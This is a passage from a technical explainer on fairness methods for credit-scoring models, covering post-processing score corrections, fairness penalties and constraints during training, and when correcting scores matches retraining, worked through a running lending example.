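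Other versions change where the correction applies. *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold* (2022) aims for fair decisions at any cut-off and can remove a chosen share of the disparity. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) requires the same share of each group to fall below a chosen threshold and matches the groups' distributions only above it, which would suit a lender that treats everyone below the threshold alike. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) uses a separate barycentre for each value of another variable, so it compares groups only among people who share that value.

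### FairScoreTransformer

Quantile matching equalises whole distributions. A lender might settle for equal averages, which is what FairScoreTransformer, a method from Wei, Ramamurthy and Calmon (2019), in *Optimized Score Transformation for Fair Classification*, can provide. It looks for new scores $s'$ that minimise

$$E\big[-s\log s' - (1-s)\log(1-s')\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \big|E[s'\mid G=g]-E[s']\big|\le\varepsilon \ \text{ for every group } g.$$

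The quantity on the left is the cross-entropy, the expected penalty for predicting outcomes with $s'$ when $s$ is the true probability. It grows without limit as a prediction becomes confidently wrong, and it also penalises moving everyone's score towards the middle to meet the target. A second version of the constraint, similar to equalised odds, compares mean scores separately among people who had the outcome and people who did not.

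The fairness constraint acts like a price $\mu$ on each person's new score. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\frac{s}{s'}-\frac{1-s}{1-s'}=\mu, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s'=\frac{1+\mu-\sqrt{(1+\mu)^2-4s\mu}}{2\mu}.$$

A positive $\mu$ lowers the score, a negative one raises it, and $\mu=0$ leaves it unchanged. When the lender uses group membership and wants equal mean scores, $\mu$ is a single number for each group, so each group gets its own increasing curve. Under the equalised-odds version, $\mu$ also varies with the score. If the lender can't use group membership, $\mu$ depends on an estimate of it from the applicant's other features, so two people with the same original score can get different new ones.

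In the running example, exactly equal means require $\mu$ to be about 0.47 in A and −0.47 in B:

| Original score | New score in A | New score in B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.86 |

Both groups now have an average score of 0.50, but a cut-off of 0.5 approves 40% of A and 60% of B. The gap was 40 points in A's favour and is now 20 points in B's favour. Wei and colleagues warn that applying a cut-off to the new scores can weaken the fairness guarantee. When they need yes-or-no decisions, they choose the cut-off with the highest accuracy on the training data. In the example, 0.6 is one such cut-off. It approves 40% of A and 30% of B with 67% accuracy, which is on the frontier.

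Wei and colleagues compared their method with ten others on four datasets: Adult, COMPAS, German credit records and a survey of American medical spending. On the Brier score, the post-processing version gave trade-offs at least as good as every competitor's in nearly all cases, with a slight exception for boosted decision trees on the medical data. It also reached smaller gaps in mean scores than the other methods. Its advantage was smaller for AUC. For accuracy, it was usually close to the best method, but it often couldn't reduce the gap in decisions as far as others could, especially on Adult. That fits the example, since the method optimises averages of scores, while the decisions depend on the cut-off.

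Some post-processing methods do not preserve the order within groups either. *A Model Ensemble-Based Post-Processing Framework for Fairness-Aware Prediction* (Zhao and Ng, 2026) averages the original score with a simpler model's score, using weights that can vary with a person's features, so two members of the same group can swap places.

### Calibration and recalibration

In the literature on these corrections, "calibration" can mean either the statistical property defined earlier or, more loosely, adjusting scores or fitting an adjustment. Wang and colleagues, for instance, fit their correction on a "calibration sample", but the corrected scores will usually not be calibrated within groups.

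They can't be if the correction equalises the groups' mean scores and base rates differ. If scores are calibrated within groups, then

$$E[S\mid G=g] = E\big[P(Y=1\mid S,G=g)\mid G=g\big] = P(Y=1\mid G=g).$$

Each group's mean score is therefore its base rate, so equal means would require equal base rates. Quantile matching would also require equal base rates, because it equalises the whole score distribution, including the mean.

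The matched scores in the example remain calibrated across all applicants. Half of the applicants who score 0.5 repay, but the rate is 60% in group A and 40% in group B, so a lender that knows each applicant's group has a reason to interpret the same score differently.

Recalibrating after a correction means fitting a new curve from scores to observed outcomes. The usual tool is isotonic regression, which finds the non-decreasing curve that fits best. What it does depends on the correction:

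- After the tenfold compression that hid the gap, one shared curve restores the original scores, and with them the 0.20 difference in means. Recalibration is thus a simple test for this kind of masking.
- After quantile matching, one shared curve changes nothing, because the scores are already calibrated overall.
- A separate curve for each group undoes the matching completely. A's applicants at 0.5 go back to 0.6 and B's go back to 0.4.

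Miroshnikov and colleagues compress the inputs that contribute most to the model's disparity. This can change the ranking because it acts on individual inputs rather than the final score. As a routine step, they then recalibrate the scores to outcomes with a monotone curve. Recalibration leaves AUC unchanged as long as it creates no new ties, and they measure the remaining disparity only afterwards.

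Recalibrating each group before a correction removes the part of the disparity that comes from scoring error. Suppose the base model had scored everyone in B 0.1 too low. The difference in means would be 0.30, of which 0.10 would be error. Recalibrating would remove that 0.10 and make the scores more accurate, leaving the 0.20 that reflects base rates. The corrections also rely on good calibration. Wei and colleagues caution that FairScoreTransformer may miss its fairness target if the original scores are poorly calibrated.

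### Calibrated scores with equal error rates

The proof rules out equal mean scores but not equal decisions. Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility result also concerns scores. Reich and Vijaykumar (2021), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, avoid it by requiring the scores to be calibrated and only the decisions based on them to have equal error rates.

Their method pools applicants. If a lender scores everyone in a pool by the share of that pool who repay, the new scores are calibrated by construction. The equalised-odds solution given earlier approves A's applicants at 0.8 and, in B, everyone at 0.6 or above plus one in nine at 0.4. Of the people it approves, 80% repay in A and 64% in B. Of those it refuses, 46.7% would repay in A and 28% in B. If the lender uses these four rates as the new scores, they are calibrated within each group, the means are still 0.60 in A and 0.40 in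 B, and a single cut-off of 0.5 now gives both groups a true positive rate of 53.3% and a false positive rate of 20%.

The 300 applicants in A who scored 0.6 now fall below the cut-off because the new scores pool them with weaker applicants. The correction works by withholding information, so a lender that could still see the original scores would want to approve those 300. Using only two scores per group is also cruder than necessary. Reich and Vijaykumar first find the best achievable error rates, then use a linear programme to find the most accurate calibrated scores that produce them, moving some people between scores at random.

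A solution with given error rates exists only if, in each group, the share of approved people who repay is at least the cut-off and the share of refused people who would repay is below it. The profit-maximising lender, with its cut-off of 0.75, can't meet the first condition because, at any error rates that A's scores allow, at most 64% of the people approved in B would repay. The only calibrated scores with equal error rates would then lead the lender to refuse everyone. Better data makes the conditions easier to meet because it raises the ROC curves.

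Reich and Vijaykumar applied the method to the Broward County COMPAS scores with a cut-off of 0.54 and removed the racial differences in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. They also used an American household survey with more than 1,800 variables to simulate a lender predicting who could pay their rent, mortgage and utility bills two years later. The lender approved only people with a score above about 0.9, and the aim was to equalize true positive rates between people with more and less education.

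| Scores | Lender's loss | True positive rate, more educated | True positive rate, less educated | Mean squared error of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 0.517 | 79.5% | 66.1% | 0.072 |
| Calibrated, with equal true positive rates | 0.532 | 72.7% | 72.7% | 0.073 |
| Most accurate without sensitive variables | 0.591 | 60.3% | 51.8% | 0.077 |

Requiring equal true positive rates raised the lender's loss by about 3%. Separate cut-offs in the style of Hardt and colleagues produced the same loss and error rates, so keeping the scores calibrated did not add to the lender's loss. Dropping the sensitive variables was worse for the lender and for creditworthy applicants in both groups.

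## How does a fairness penalty in training work, and how far does it depend on the model?

The corrections so far all start from a finished score. With a fairness regulariser, the lender instead trains the model itself to minimise

$$L(\theta)+\lambda\,D(\theta),$$

where $L$ is the prediction loss, such as the average cross-entropy, $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, and $D$ is the disparity, with its weight $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0$ the result is the base model. The two terms can use different data. Ţifrea, Lahoti and colleagues (2024), in *FRAPPÉ*, give a general version in which a lender could compute the loss on all its past customers and the disparity only on those whose group it knows.

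### One step of training

Suppose $D$ is the squared gap between the groups' mean scores, $(m_A-m_B)^2$. Many models first compute a person's log-odds $z$, which can be any number, and convert it to a score with $s=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly moves the log-odds a little in the direction that lowers the objective. In the running example, the gradient for one applicant is proportional to

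$$(s-y)+4\lambda(m_A-m_B)\,s(1-s)\ \text{ in A},\qquad (s-y)-4\lambda(m_A-m_B)\,s(1-s)\ \text{ in B},$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not. Each step subtracts a multiple of this from $z$.

The first part comes from the prediction loss. It raises the scores of people who repaid and lowers those of people who defaulted, and because the example's scores are calibrated, these pushes cancel out at every score. The second part lowers every score in A and raises every score in B, whether or not the person repaid. It is strongest near 0.5, where $s(1-s)$ is largest. With $\lambda=1$ and one large step that subtracts the whole expression, the scores change as follows:

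| Original score | A after one step | B after one step | A when training ends | B when training ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.84 |

The first step cuts the gap in mean scores from 0.20 to 0.13. A's scores are then below A's actual repayment rates, so the prediction loss starts to push them back up, and it pushes B's back down. Training ends where the pushes balance, at a gap of about 0.075. This assumes a model flexible enough to give each combination of group and original score its own new score. (The balance condition is then the FairScoreTransformer equation, with $\mu$ equal to $4\lambda$ times the remaining gap in A and minus that in B.)

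Few real models are so flexible. A logistic regression uses the same weight on each input for everyone, so the penalty can only act by changing those shared weights. Broadly, it lowers the weight on any input that tends to be higher in group A, which also hurts applicants from group B who do well on that input.

### Why decisions can stay unequal

None of the scores in the table has crossed 0.5, so the lender still approves 70% of A and 30% of B, although the gap in mean scores has fallen by more than 60%. No value of $\lambda$ closes the approval gap. Raising $\lambda$ to about 3.25 shrinks the gap in means to 0.03 but leaves the approval gap at 40 points. Just above that value, A's applicants at 0.6 drop below the cut-off and B's applicants at 0.4 rise above it at the same time. The lender then approves 40% of A and 60% of B, with 64% accuracy. This is a 20-point gap in B's favour, and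 accuracy on the frontier is 68% for a gap of that size.

Gradient descent can't minimise a penalty on the approval gap itself, because a decision changes only when a score crosses the cut-off. A tiny change in a score usually changes no decision, so the gradient is zero. Researchers therefore penalise a surrogate, a smooth quantity that they expect to fall along with the disparity. *Understanding Fairness Surrogate Functions in Algorithmic Fairness* (2023) shows that a surrogate based on how far wrongly approved people are from the cut-off can be exactly zero while false positive rates differ. The surrogate adds up distances, whereas a false positive rate counts people, so a few wrongly approved people far above the cut-off in one group can offset many just above it in the other.

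### Four kinds of penalty

The simplest surrogate is the covariance, or correlation, between score and group membership. With two groups the covariance equals $p_A\,p_B\,(m_A-m_B)$, so it is zero whenever the mean scores are equal, and it has the weakness just described. It can still work well in practice. In *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019) added a correlation penalty to a Google classifier that flags items for breaking a product policy. They computed it only on items that complied with the policy, to equalise false positive rates. One group's ratio of false positive rate to everyone else's fell from 1.44 to 1.05. With a further penalty for a second group, that group's ratio fell to 1.11, but only because everyone else's false positive rate rose while its own did not fall.

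Mutual information measures how much knowing one variable reveals about another, and is zero only if the two are independent. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, penalise the mutual information between the predicted outcome $\hat Y$ and the group:

$$\sum_{g}\sum_{\hat y} P(\hat y,g)\,\ln\frac{P(\hat y,g)}{P(\hat y)\,P(g)}.$$

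This penalty uses each group's mean score as the estimate of its probability of a favourable prediction. With a yes-or-no outcome, the penalty is therefore zero whenever the means are equal, as covariance is, although it sounds stricter. In the running example, it falls from 0.020 to 0.003 by the end of the training run in the table, although no decision changes.

Kamishima and colleagues tested the method on 16,281 records from the Adult dataset, predicting high income and penalising dependence on sex.

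| Penalty weight | Accuracy | Gap between men and women in predicted high earners |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 18.9 points |
| 5 | 84.2% | 14.3 points |
| 15 | 80.1% | 5.0 points |
| 30 | 76.9% | 1.0 point |

Only about 24% of the people in the data had a high income, so a model that predicted low income for everyone would be about 76% accurate. At a penalty weight of 30, the gap has nearly gone, but the model has lost most of its accuracy advantage over that baseline. A simple alternative, which adjusted a naive Bayes classifier until the gap disappeared, was 81.3% accurate. Kamishima and colleagues think their penalty has an advantage when some useful inputs are unrelated to the group, because training can then make the model rely more on those inputs. *MIFair* (2026) generalises the penalty to other fairness definitions and estimates it from minibatches, the small random samples that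 neural networks train on. A group that makes up 5% of the data would contribute about 13 people to a batch of 256, so the estimate would be noisy.

Distribution matching compares all of the scores, where covariance compares only their means. MinDiff, a method from Prost, Qian and colleagues (2019), in *Toward a better trade-off between performance and fairness with kernel-based distribution matching*, penalises the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). This uses a similarity function $k$ that is 1 for identical scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart:

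$$\text{MMD}=\operatorname{avg}\,k(a,a')+\operatorname{avg}\,k(b,b')-2\operatorname{avg}\,k(a,b),$$

where $a,a'$ are scores from A and $b,b'$ scores from B. If people resemble members of the other group as much as members of their own, the result is zero. Changing the fairness definition means changing who enters the averages. *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* (2025) matches scores only among people with the favourable outcome to equalise true positive rates, and within every outcome class for equalised odds.

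Prost and colleagues started from a neural network with 84.5% accuracy on Adult and a 12-point gap in false positive rates. An MMD penalty brought the gap below 1 point while keeping accuracy above 83%. A correlation penalty never brought the gap below 2 points, and accuracy fell to about 65% as they increased its weight. MMD is still a surrogate. If everyone in A scored 0.51 and everyone in B scored 0.49, the MMD with their settings would be only 0.08 out of a possible 2, yet a cut-off of 0.5 would approve all of A and none of B.

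The last kind of penalty relies on an adversary, the second model that tries to guess group membership. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train both together. For demographic parity the adversary receives only the prediction. For equalised odds it also receives the true outcome, so it can gain only from information about the group that the outcome doesn't already contain. If $L_P$ is the prediction loss and $L_A$ the adversary's loss, each step moves the first model's parameters against

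$$\nabla L_P-\operatorname{proj}_{\nabla L_A}\nabla L_P-\alpha\,\nabla L_A.$$

The middle term removes any part of the step toward better prediction that would also change the adversary's loss. The last term makes the adversary's guesses worse, with $\alpha$ in the role of $\lambda$.

Zhang and colleagues nearly equalised both error rates between men and women on the Adult dataset, and accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%. The share of high earners whom the model missed rose from 36.7% to 43.5% among men and barely changed among women, from 44.9% to 44.6%. The gap on that measure therefore narrowed mostly because the model missed more high-earning men.

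Their first attempts got stuck in solutions closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds, so they had to increase $\alpha$ and shrink the steps during training. They call the method "often touchy" because wrong settings quickly make it diverge. Their proof of fairness assumes that both models converge and that the losses have a convenient shape, which they accept is untrue of most neural networks. Beutel and colleagues also tried an adversary on the Google classifier. It reduced the ratio of false positive rates to 1.04, slightly better than the correlation penalty's 1.05, but they preferred the penalty because it trained more reliably.

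### Why λ is a poor dial

Suppose the lender could avoid surrogates altogether. It may use group membership, and it minimises the error rate plus $\lambda$ times the approval gap. Each of the 400 reversals on the frontier adds 0.2 expected errors among 2,000 applicants, or 0.0001 to the error rate, and narrows the gap by 0.001. It therefore changes the objective by

$$0.0001-0.001\,\lambda.$$

This is positive when $\lambda$ is below 0.1 and negative when it is above. Since the calculation is the same for every reversal, the lender makes none or all of them. The approval gap is 40 points at $\lambda=0.099$ and zero at $\lambda=0.101$. At exactly 0.1, every point on the frontier ties. A lender that wanted a 20-point gap could not get one by choosing $\lambda$.

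With the continuous scores used earlier, the approval gap shrinks smoothly as the penalty weight $\lambda$ rises. Reducing the gap by $r$ (0.2 for 20 percentage points) adds $0.25r^2$ to the error rate, so the lender keeps reducing it until the marginal increase in error, $0.5r$, equals $\lambda$. A weight of 0.1 removes 20 points, and a weight of 0.2 removes all 40. But the lender would have to know how its scores were distributed to work this out, and the same weight would have a different effect in another population.

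Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are the wrong default for requirements that a model must meet. A penalty can reach only trade-offs on the convex envelope of the trade-off curve, and with neural networks the curve is not guaranteed to be convex. In their simplest example, the solution ignores the requirement at every weight below 1 and overshoots it at every weight above 1. Even when a suitable weight exists, finding it takes trial and error, and each attempt requires a full training run. In a test where half of a network's parameters had to be set to zero, a systematic search needed seven runs. They also worry about accountability, because an organisation that lowers $\lambda$ has relaxed its fairness requirement, but the change can look like routine tuning.

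A fairness penalty can also make individual decisions harder to explain. Without a penalty, the best decision about an applicant depends only on that applicant's score. *Using Property Elicitation to Understand the Impacts of Fairness Regularizers* (2023) gives an example with two people, one from each group, and a penalty on a gap in error rates. Someone slightly more likely than not to have the favourable outcome can then receive the unfavourable decision, depending on the other person's chances.

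### Training under a constraint

A constraint states the permitted disparity, for instance an approval gap of at most 20 points, and leaves the training procedure to find the weight needed to meet it. The standard tool is the Lagrangian, which looks like the penalised objective except that the weight is a multiplier that changes during training. The multiplier rises while the model violates the constraint and falls when the model satisfies it with a margin. As Ramirez and colleagues point out, a fixed penalty is the special case in which the multiplier never changes. They trained a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. None of the penalty weights they tried brought the average to 70%, while the Lagrangian method did so across a wide range of settings.

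Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, apply this idea to any learner that accepts weighted examples. Their exponentiated gradient method repeats three operations:

1. Convert the current multipliers into a weight for each past case.
2. Train an ordinary classifier on the weighted cases.
3. Measure the remaining disparity and raise the multipliers on the constraints that the classifier violates.

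In the running example, a penalty $\lambda$ on A's higher approval rate gives repayers in A and defaulters in B a weight of $1-2\lambda$, and defaulters in A and repayers in B a weight of $1+2\lambda$. At $\lambda=0.1$ the weights are 0.8 and 1.2. Among A's applicants at 0.6, the 180 repayers and the 120 defaulters then have the same total weight, 144, so an ordinary learner gets the same weighted error whether it approves or refuses them. With $\lambda$ slightly below 0.1, it returns the original rule, which has a 40-point gap, and with $\lambda$ slightly above 0.1, it returns the rule that approves 40% of A and 60% of B.

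The method's final output is a lottery over the classifiers from all the rounds. Neither rule alone gives the 20-point gap in A's favour that the lender wants, but using the original rule two-thirds of the time and the other rule one-third of the time does. This mixture has 68% accuracy, which is on the frontier. Agarwal and colleagues prove that their method comes as close as desired to the lowest training error of any such lottery. It covers demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalised odds, but not calibration.

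*FIFA* (2022) notes that the lottery requires the lender to store every intermediate model, so for large models people prefer a simpler version that tries a grid of multipliers and keeps the single best classifier. That version brings back the problem of the dial. Exponentiated gradient also returns only yes-or-no decisions, so a lender with a fixed lending budget can't adjust a score cut-off to stay within it.

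Cruz, Belém and colleagues (2022), in *FairGBM*, build the constraint into gradient-boosted decision trees, a common choice for tables of customer data. Boosting adds small trees one at a time, and each new tree follows the gradient of the loss left by the earlier ones. FairGBM adds a smooth surrogate of the disparity to that gradient. For false positives, the surrogate is $\log(1+e^{z})$ averaged over the people in a group with the negative outcome. After each tree, the multiplier changes according to the real gap in decisions:

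$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(\text{actual gap}-\varepsilon)\},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted gap and $\eta$ a step size. The trees still follow a surrogate, but a small surrogate can no longer hide a large gap, because the multiplier keeps rising until the decisions themselves meet the target.

Cruz and colleagues predicted income from 1.6 million American census records while equalising false negative rates between men and women. On a scale where 100% means equal rates, ordinary boosting reached 74.6%, exponentiated gradient 93.8% and FairGBM 99.3%, all with accuracy between 81% and 82%. They also tested fraud detection on a bank's account applications, where a model could wrongly block at most 5% of legitimate customers. FairGBM caught 65.9% of the fraud and the grid version of the reductions method caught 23.7%, although the grid version was fairer. They could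 not test exponentiated gradient on this task because it produces no score.

A constraint is easier to audit than a penalty, but Ramirez and colleagues accept that a model can meet its constraint on the training data and violate it on new cases. They also think a penalty is reasonable when fairness is one preference among several and nobody has set a required level of fairness.

### What each approach demands of an organisation

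| Approach | What it needs from the model | What must change for a new fairness target | Group membership at decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty or adversary | Training by gradients, and access to the training code | The whole model | Not needed |
| Exponentiated gradient | A learner that accepts weighted cases | A series of models | Not needed |
| FairGBM | Gradient boosting | The whole model | Not needed |
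| Separate cut-offs | Scores only | The cut-offs | Needed |

A fairness penalty often applies to more models in theory than its software supports. Kamishima and colleagues designed theirs for any model that outputs probabilities, but *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of standardised descriptions of fairness methods, lists the version in the AIF360 toolkit as working only with logistic regression. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *An Operational Perspective to Fairness Interventions*, write from experience at LinkedIn that a regulariser built for one model may fail on another because it relies on convexity or on gradients. A company with many models and one central fairness team would have to adapt and tune the penalty for each model. With post-processing, the same team can run a live test of the existing model with and without the correction. This assessment is qualitative, but it fits the requirements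 in the table.

Lack of access to training can rule out in-processing. Ţifrea and colleagues give the example of automated machine-learning platforms, where customers have little or no control over the training objective. Users of closed language models now face the same obstacle, and *Group Fairness Meets the Black Box* proposes post-processing for these models. Even a lender with full access may need a regulator's approval to change a risk model, as Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) point out in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*.

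A lender that does have access must retrain the model for every value of $\lambda$ and every fairness definition it wants to compare, whereas with post-processing it only recalculates the cut-offs. Ţifrea and colleagues avoid most of that retraining by using the penalty to train a small add-on to a finished model.

In-processing methods can target more kinds of disparity than post-processing methods. Ţifrea and colleagues cite a survey of 341 fairness methods that counted more than 200 in-processing methods and only 56 post-processing ones, with many of the post-processing methods limited to particular definitions of fairness or to two groups. A penalty needs only a number that measures the disparity, so it can handle a protected characteristic such as age without first dividing people into groups. It also suits organisations that know group membership for some past cases but not for new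 ones. In the case Beutel and colleagues describe, only a small number of users had shared their demographic details, so Google could use those details in training but could not set a separate cut-off for each group.

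## When is correcting the scores as good as retraining?

A lender that corrects a finished score works only with each applicant's score and group. Retraining the model lets the lender use every input, so it might find fair rules that no cut-off on the old score can reproduce. Whether such rules exist depends on how much of the useful information in the inputs the score retains.

### If the score is the true probability

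Retraining can't improve on correcting the scores when each applicant's score is Bayes optimal, meaning that it is the true probability of repayment given every recorded feature and the applicant's group. Hardt and colleagues prove that some fair rule using only score and group then does at least as well as any other fair rule. Their result holds for any measure of loss and any fairness definition that depends only on groups, outcomes and decisions.

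The proof starts with the best fair rule, however complicated, and constructs an imitation of it. In the running example, suppose the rule approves the 100 homeowners and refuses the 200 tenants among group A's 300 applicants with a score of 0.6. The imitation approves a random 100 of the 300. Because the score already takes home ownership into account, homeowners and tenants who score 0.6 repay exactly as often, so 60 of the 100 approved applicants are expected to repay under either rule. Doing the same at every score in each group leaves the approval rates, error rates and accuracy unchanged. The imitation needs only the score, the group and a lottery, and the best group-specific cut-offs are at least as good as any rule of that kind.

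The argument has limits. It doesn't cover fairness definitions that refer to the features themselves, such as a requirement to treat similar applicants alike. It also needs the group label at decision time. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Optimal Fair Classifier in Multi-Class Classification*, work out the best rule for a lender that has no such label. Under demographic parity, it chooses the decision $i$ with the highest value of

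$$\eta_i(x)+\sum_g \lambda_{i,g}\left(1-\frac{P(g\mid x)}{P(g)}\right),$$

where $\eta_i(x)$ is the probability that decision $i$ is correct for someone with features $x$, and the $\lambda$s are weights that the fairness target determines. The lender therefore needs a second score, the probability of belonging to each group. Given both, retraining and correction again aim at the same rule, and the paper contains one algorithm of each kind with a proof that both converge to the same frontier.

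### If the score is only close to it

No lender has the true probabilities, so Hardt and colleagues also bound the loss from using an approximation. Pick a group, an outcome and a cut-off, for instance A's repayers and 0.5. Compare the share of those people above the cut-off under the lender's score with the share under the true probability. The largest difference over all groups, outcomes and cut-offs is the conditional Kolmogorov distance, $d_K$. For equalised odds or equal opportunity, and a loss between 0 and 1, the best rule the lender can derive from its own score satisfies

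$$\text{loss}\ \le\ \text{loss of the best fair rule}+2\sqrt2\,d_K.$$

If no share differs by more than 2 percentage points, the lender's accuracy is at most 5.7 points lower than that of the best fair rule.

The proof uses the ROC curves. Each point on a group's curve gives the shares scoring above a cut-off, so a small $d_K$ means that the curve lies close to the one the true probability would give. The best fair rule is a single point inside both groups' hulls. With the lender's score, each hull still contains a point near it, but the two points may differ, and equalised odds requires them to be the same. Both hulls also contain the corners where the lender refuses everyone or approves everyone. The lender can therefore bring the two points together, still close to the best fair rule, by refusing some applicants in one group and approving some in the other at random, regardless of score.

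The bound can be far too pessimistic. If the lender halves every true probability, $d_K$ is at least 0.83 in the running example and the bound is useless, but halving the cut-offs restores every decision. The theorem also assumes the distribution of scores is known, whereas a real lender estimates it from a sample.

### If the score is calibrated but has lost information

Many real scores are roughly right on average but don't reflect distinctions that the data could support. Suppose the lender's model doesn't distinguish applicants at 0.4 from applicants at 0.6 in the same group. It gives all 500 of them in A a score of 0.52 and all 500 in B a score of 0.48, which are their actual repayment rates. The scores are calibrated within groups but coarser than before. With equal approval rates, the most accurate rule now gets 64.4% of decisions right, compared with 66% using the finer scores.

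Xian, Yin and Zhao (2022), in *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing*, prove the general version for demographic parity, with any number of groups and outcomes. If the score is calibrated within each group, their correction gives the most accurate fair rule that can be derived from that score. They treat the score and group as the only information about an applicant. Given only that information, a calibrated score is the true probability, so the result for perfect scores applies.

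Xian and colleagues also prove a limit on the extra error compared with the best fair rule of any kind. For yes-or-no outcomes, the extra error is at most twice the average absolute difference between the lender's score and the true probability. In the example, the average difference is 0.048, so the limit is 9.6 percentage points, and the actual loss is 1.6 points. They expect that recalibrating each group's scores first would raise accuracy, but did not test this.

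*Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives an exact solution for another definition, predictive parity. It requires that approved applicants repay at the same rate in every group, and that refused applicants would have repaid at the same rate in every group. A shared cut-off usually violates it even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. At a cut-off of 0.5 in the running example, 71.4% of approved applicants repay in A and 66.7% in B, while 33.3% of refused applicants would have repaid in A and 28.6% in B. The algorithm finds the pairs of repayment rates, one for approved and one for refused applicants, that each group's scores allow. It then picks the best pair available in both groups. It needs only scores and group membership.

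One optimal solution here approves an extra 125 of A's applicants at 0.4, which brings A's two rates down to B's. Accuracy falls only to 68.75%, but the approval gap widens from 40 points to 52.5. An equally accurate solution refuses 125 more people in B and produces the same gap. The method finds the best rule for the chosen definition of fairness, but that rule can move the lender further from meeting another definition.

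### Two counterexamples

Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, show that a score can lose all the information a fair rule would need. A new example population has 1,000 repayers and 1,000 defaulters. Group membership matches the outcome 90% of the time, with 900 repayers in group A and 900 defaulters in group B. A yes-or-no feature $X$, such as having a steady income, matches the outcome 80% of the time, and among people with the same outcome it is equally common in both groups.

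| Group | $X$ | People | Of whom repay | True probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | 740 | 720 | 0.973 |
| A | No | 260 | 180 | 0.692 |
| B | Yes | 260 | 80 | 0.308 |
| B | No | 740 | 20 | 0.027 |

The most accurate yes-or-no classifier approves everyone with a probability above 0.5, which means all of A and none of B. It ignores $X$ and is wrong 10% of the time. Suppose the lender then corrects these decisions for equalised odds. Everyone in a group has the same original decision, so the lender can only choose one approval probability per group, and the two probabilities must be the same for the true positive rates to be equal. Approval is then independent of repayment, and the error rate is 50%. Approving everyone with a steady income would instead satisfy equalised odds exactly, with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups, and an error rate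 of only 20%.

The base model's probabilities were correct, but rounding them to decisions before the correction reduced accuracy. If the lender keeps the four probabilities, it can set a cut-off of 0.8 in A and 0.2 in B. Each cut-off falls between that group's two scores, so the lender approves exactly the people with $X$ and reaches 20% error again. Woodworth and colleagues note that this repair works for strictly convex training losses, such as squared error, provided the model is unrestricted. It doesn't work for the hinge loss, which support vector machines use, because training on that loss also produces a model that copies group membership.

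Their second counterexample holds even if the lender uses squared error and keeps the scores. In it, the model can use only one input. Group membership predicts best, so the model uses it and gives everyone in A a score of 0.9 and everyone in B 0.1. Correcting these scores for equalised odds again leaves a constant, 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. The best fair one-input model would have used $X$, with scores of 0.8 and 0.2 and a squared error of 0.16. Separate cut-offs can't help because the model never used $X$.

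These scores are perfectly calibrated within groups, since 90% of A and 10% of B repay. Calibration ensures that the correction uses whatever information the score contains, but it can't recover information from an input that the model left out. Ordinary logistic regression with both inputs would reproduce all four probabilities, so the correction fails here because the model was limited to one input. Real models rarely face a restriction that severe, and group membership rarely predicts an outcome 90% of the time. A short scorecard could still have a milder version of this problem if it drops an input that adds little to overall accuracy but would matter once the lender has to equalise error rates.

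### Putting the missing information back

One remedy is to use a stricter requirement than calibration within groups. *Multicalibrated Regression for Downstream Fairness* (Globus-Harris, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) uses multicalibration, which requires a score to be right on average within many overlapping subsets of people. The subsets depend on the restricted class of models. For every model in the class, the score must also match the actual repayment rate among the people in each group who have that score and whom the model would approve.

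The one-input score fails this test. One model in the class approves people with $X$, and among A's applicants scored at 0.9, 97.3% of those with $X$ repay, compared with 69.2% of those without it. Fixing the discrepancy changes the score to 0.973 for applicants with $X$ and 0.692 for those without it. Making the same kind of correction in B gives the lender the four probabilities it needs.

Globus-Harris and colleagues prove that corrected decisions from such a score are nearly as accurate as the best fair model in the class. If the score misses exact multicalibration by $\alpha$, the extra error is at most $4\sqrt\alpha+5\alpha$. Even $\alpha=0.0001$ allows about 4 percentage points of extra error, so a tight bound requires a very small $\alpha$. Learning the score takes roughly as much data and computation as training one fair model, but the lender can reuse the score for other fairness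 targets. The corrected rule may also fall outside the restricted class, so a lender that allowed only one input to keep its model simple might have to give up that simplicity.

In a preliminary test on Pennsylvania census data, Globus-Harris and colleagues corrected the scores of ordinary boosted trees without first making them multicalibrated. The correction kept the largest weighted gap in false positive rates below the target of 0.01, with an error rate of 19.9%. This suggests that an ordinary flexible model may retain enough information for the correction to work, although the researchers did not compare the corrected trees with a retrained fair model.

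Woodworth and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. A lender would train a yes-or-no classifier under an approximate fairness constraint on half its data, then use the other half to correct the remaining disparity. If training leaves a gap between groups of at most $\alpha$ in both error rates, the correction adds at most $\alpha$ to the overall error. The second step matters because training alone gives a weaker guarantee against disparity among new applicants as the model class gets more complex. The correction sets only a few numbers, so its guarantee depends on the amount of data for the rarest combination of group and outcome, not on the model's complexity. The method uses the data almost as efficiently as possible, but its first step is computationally impractical for most model classes.

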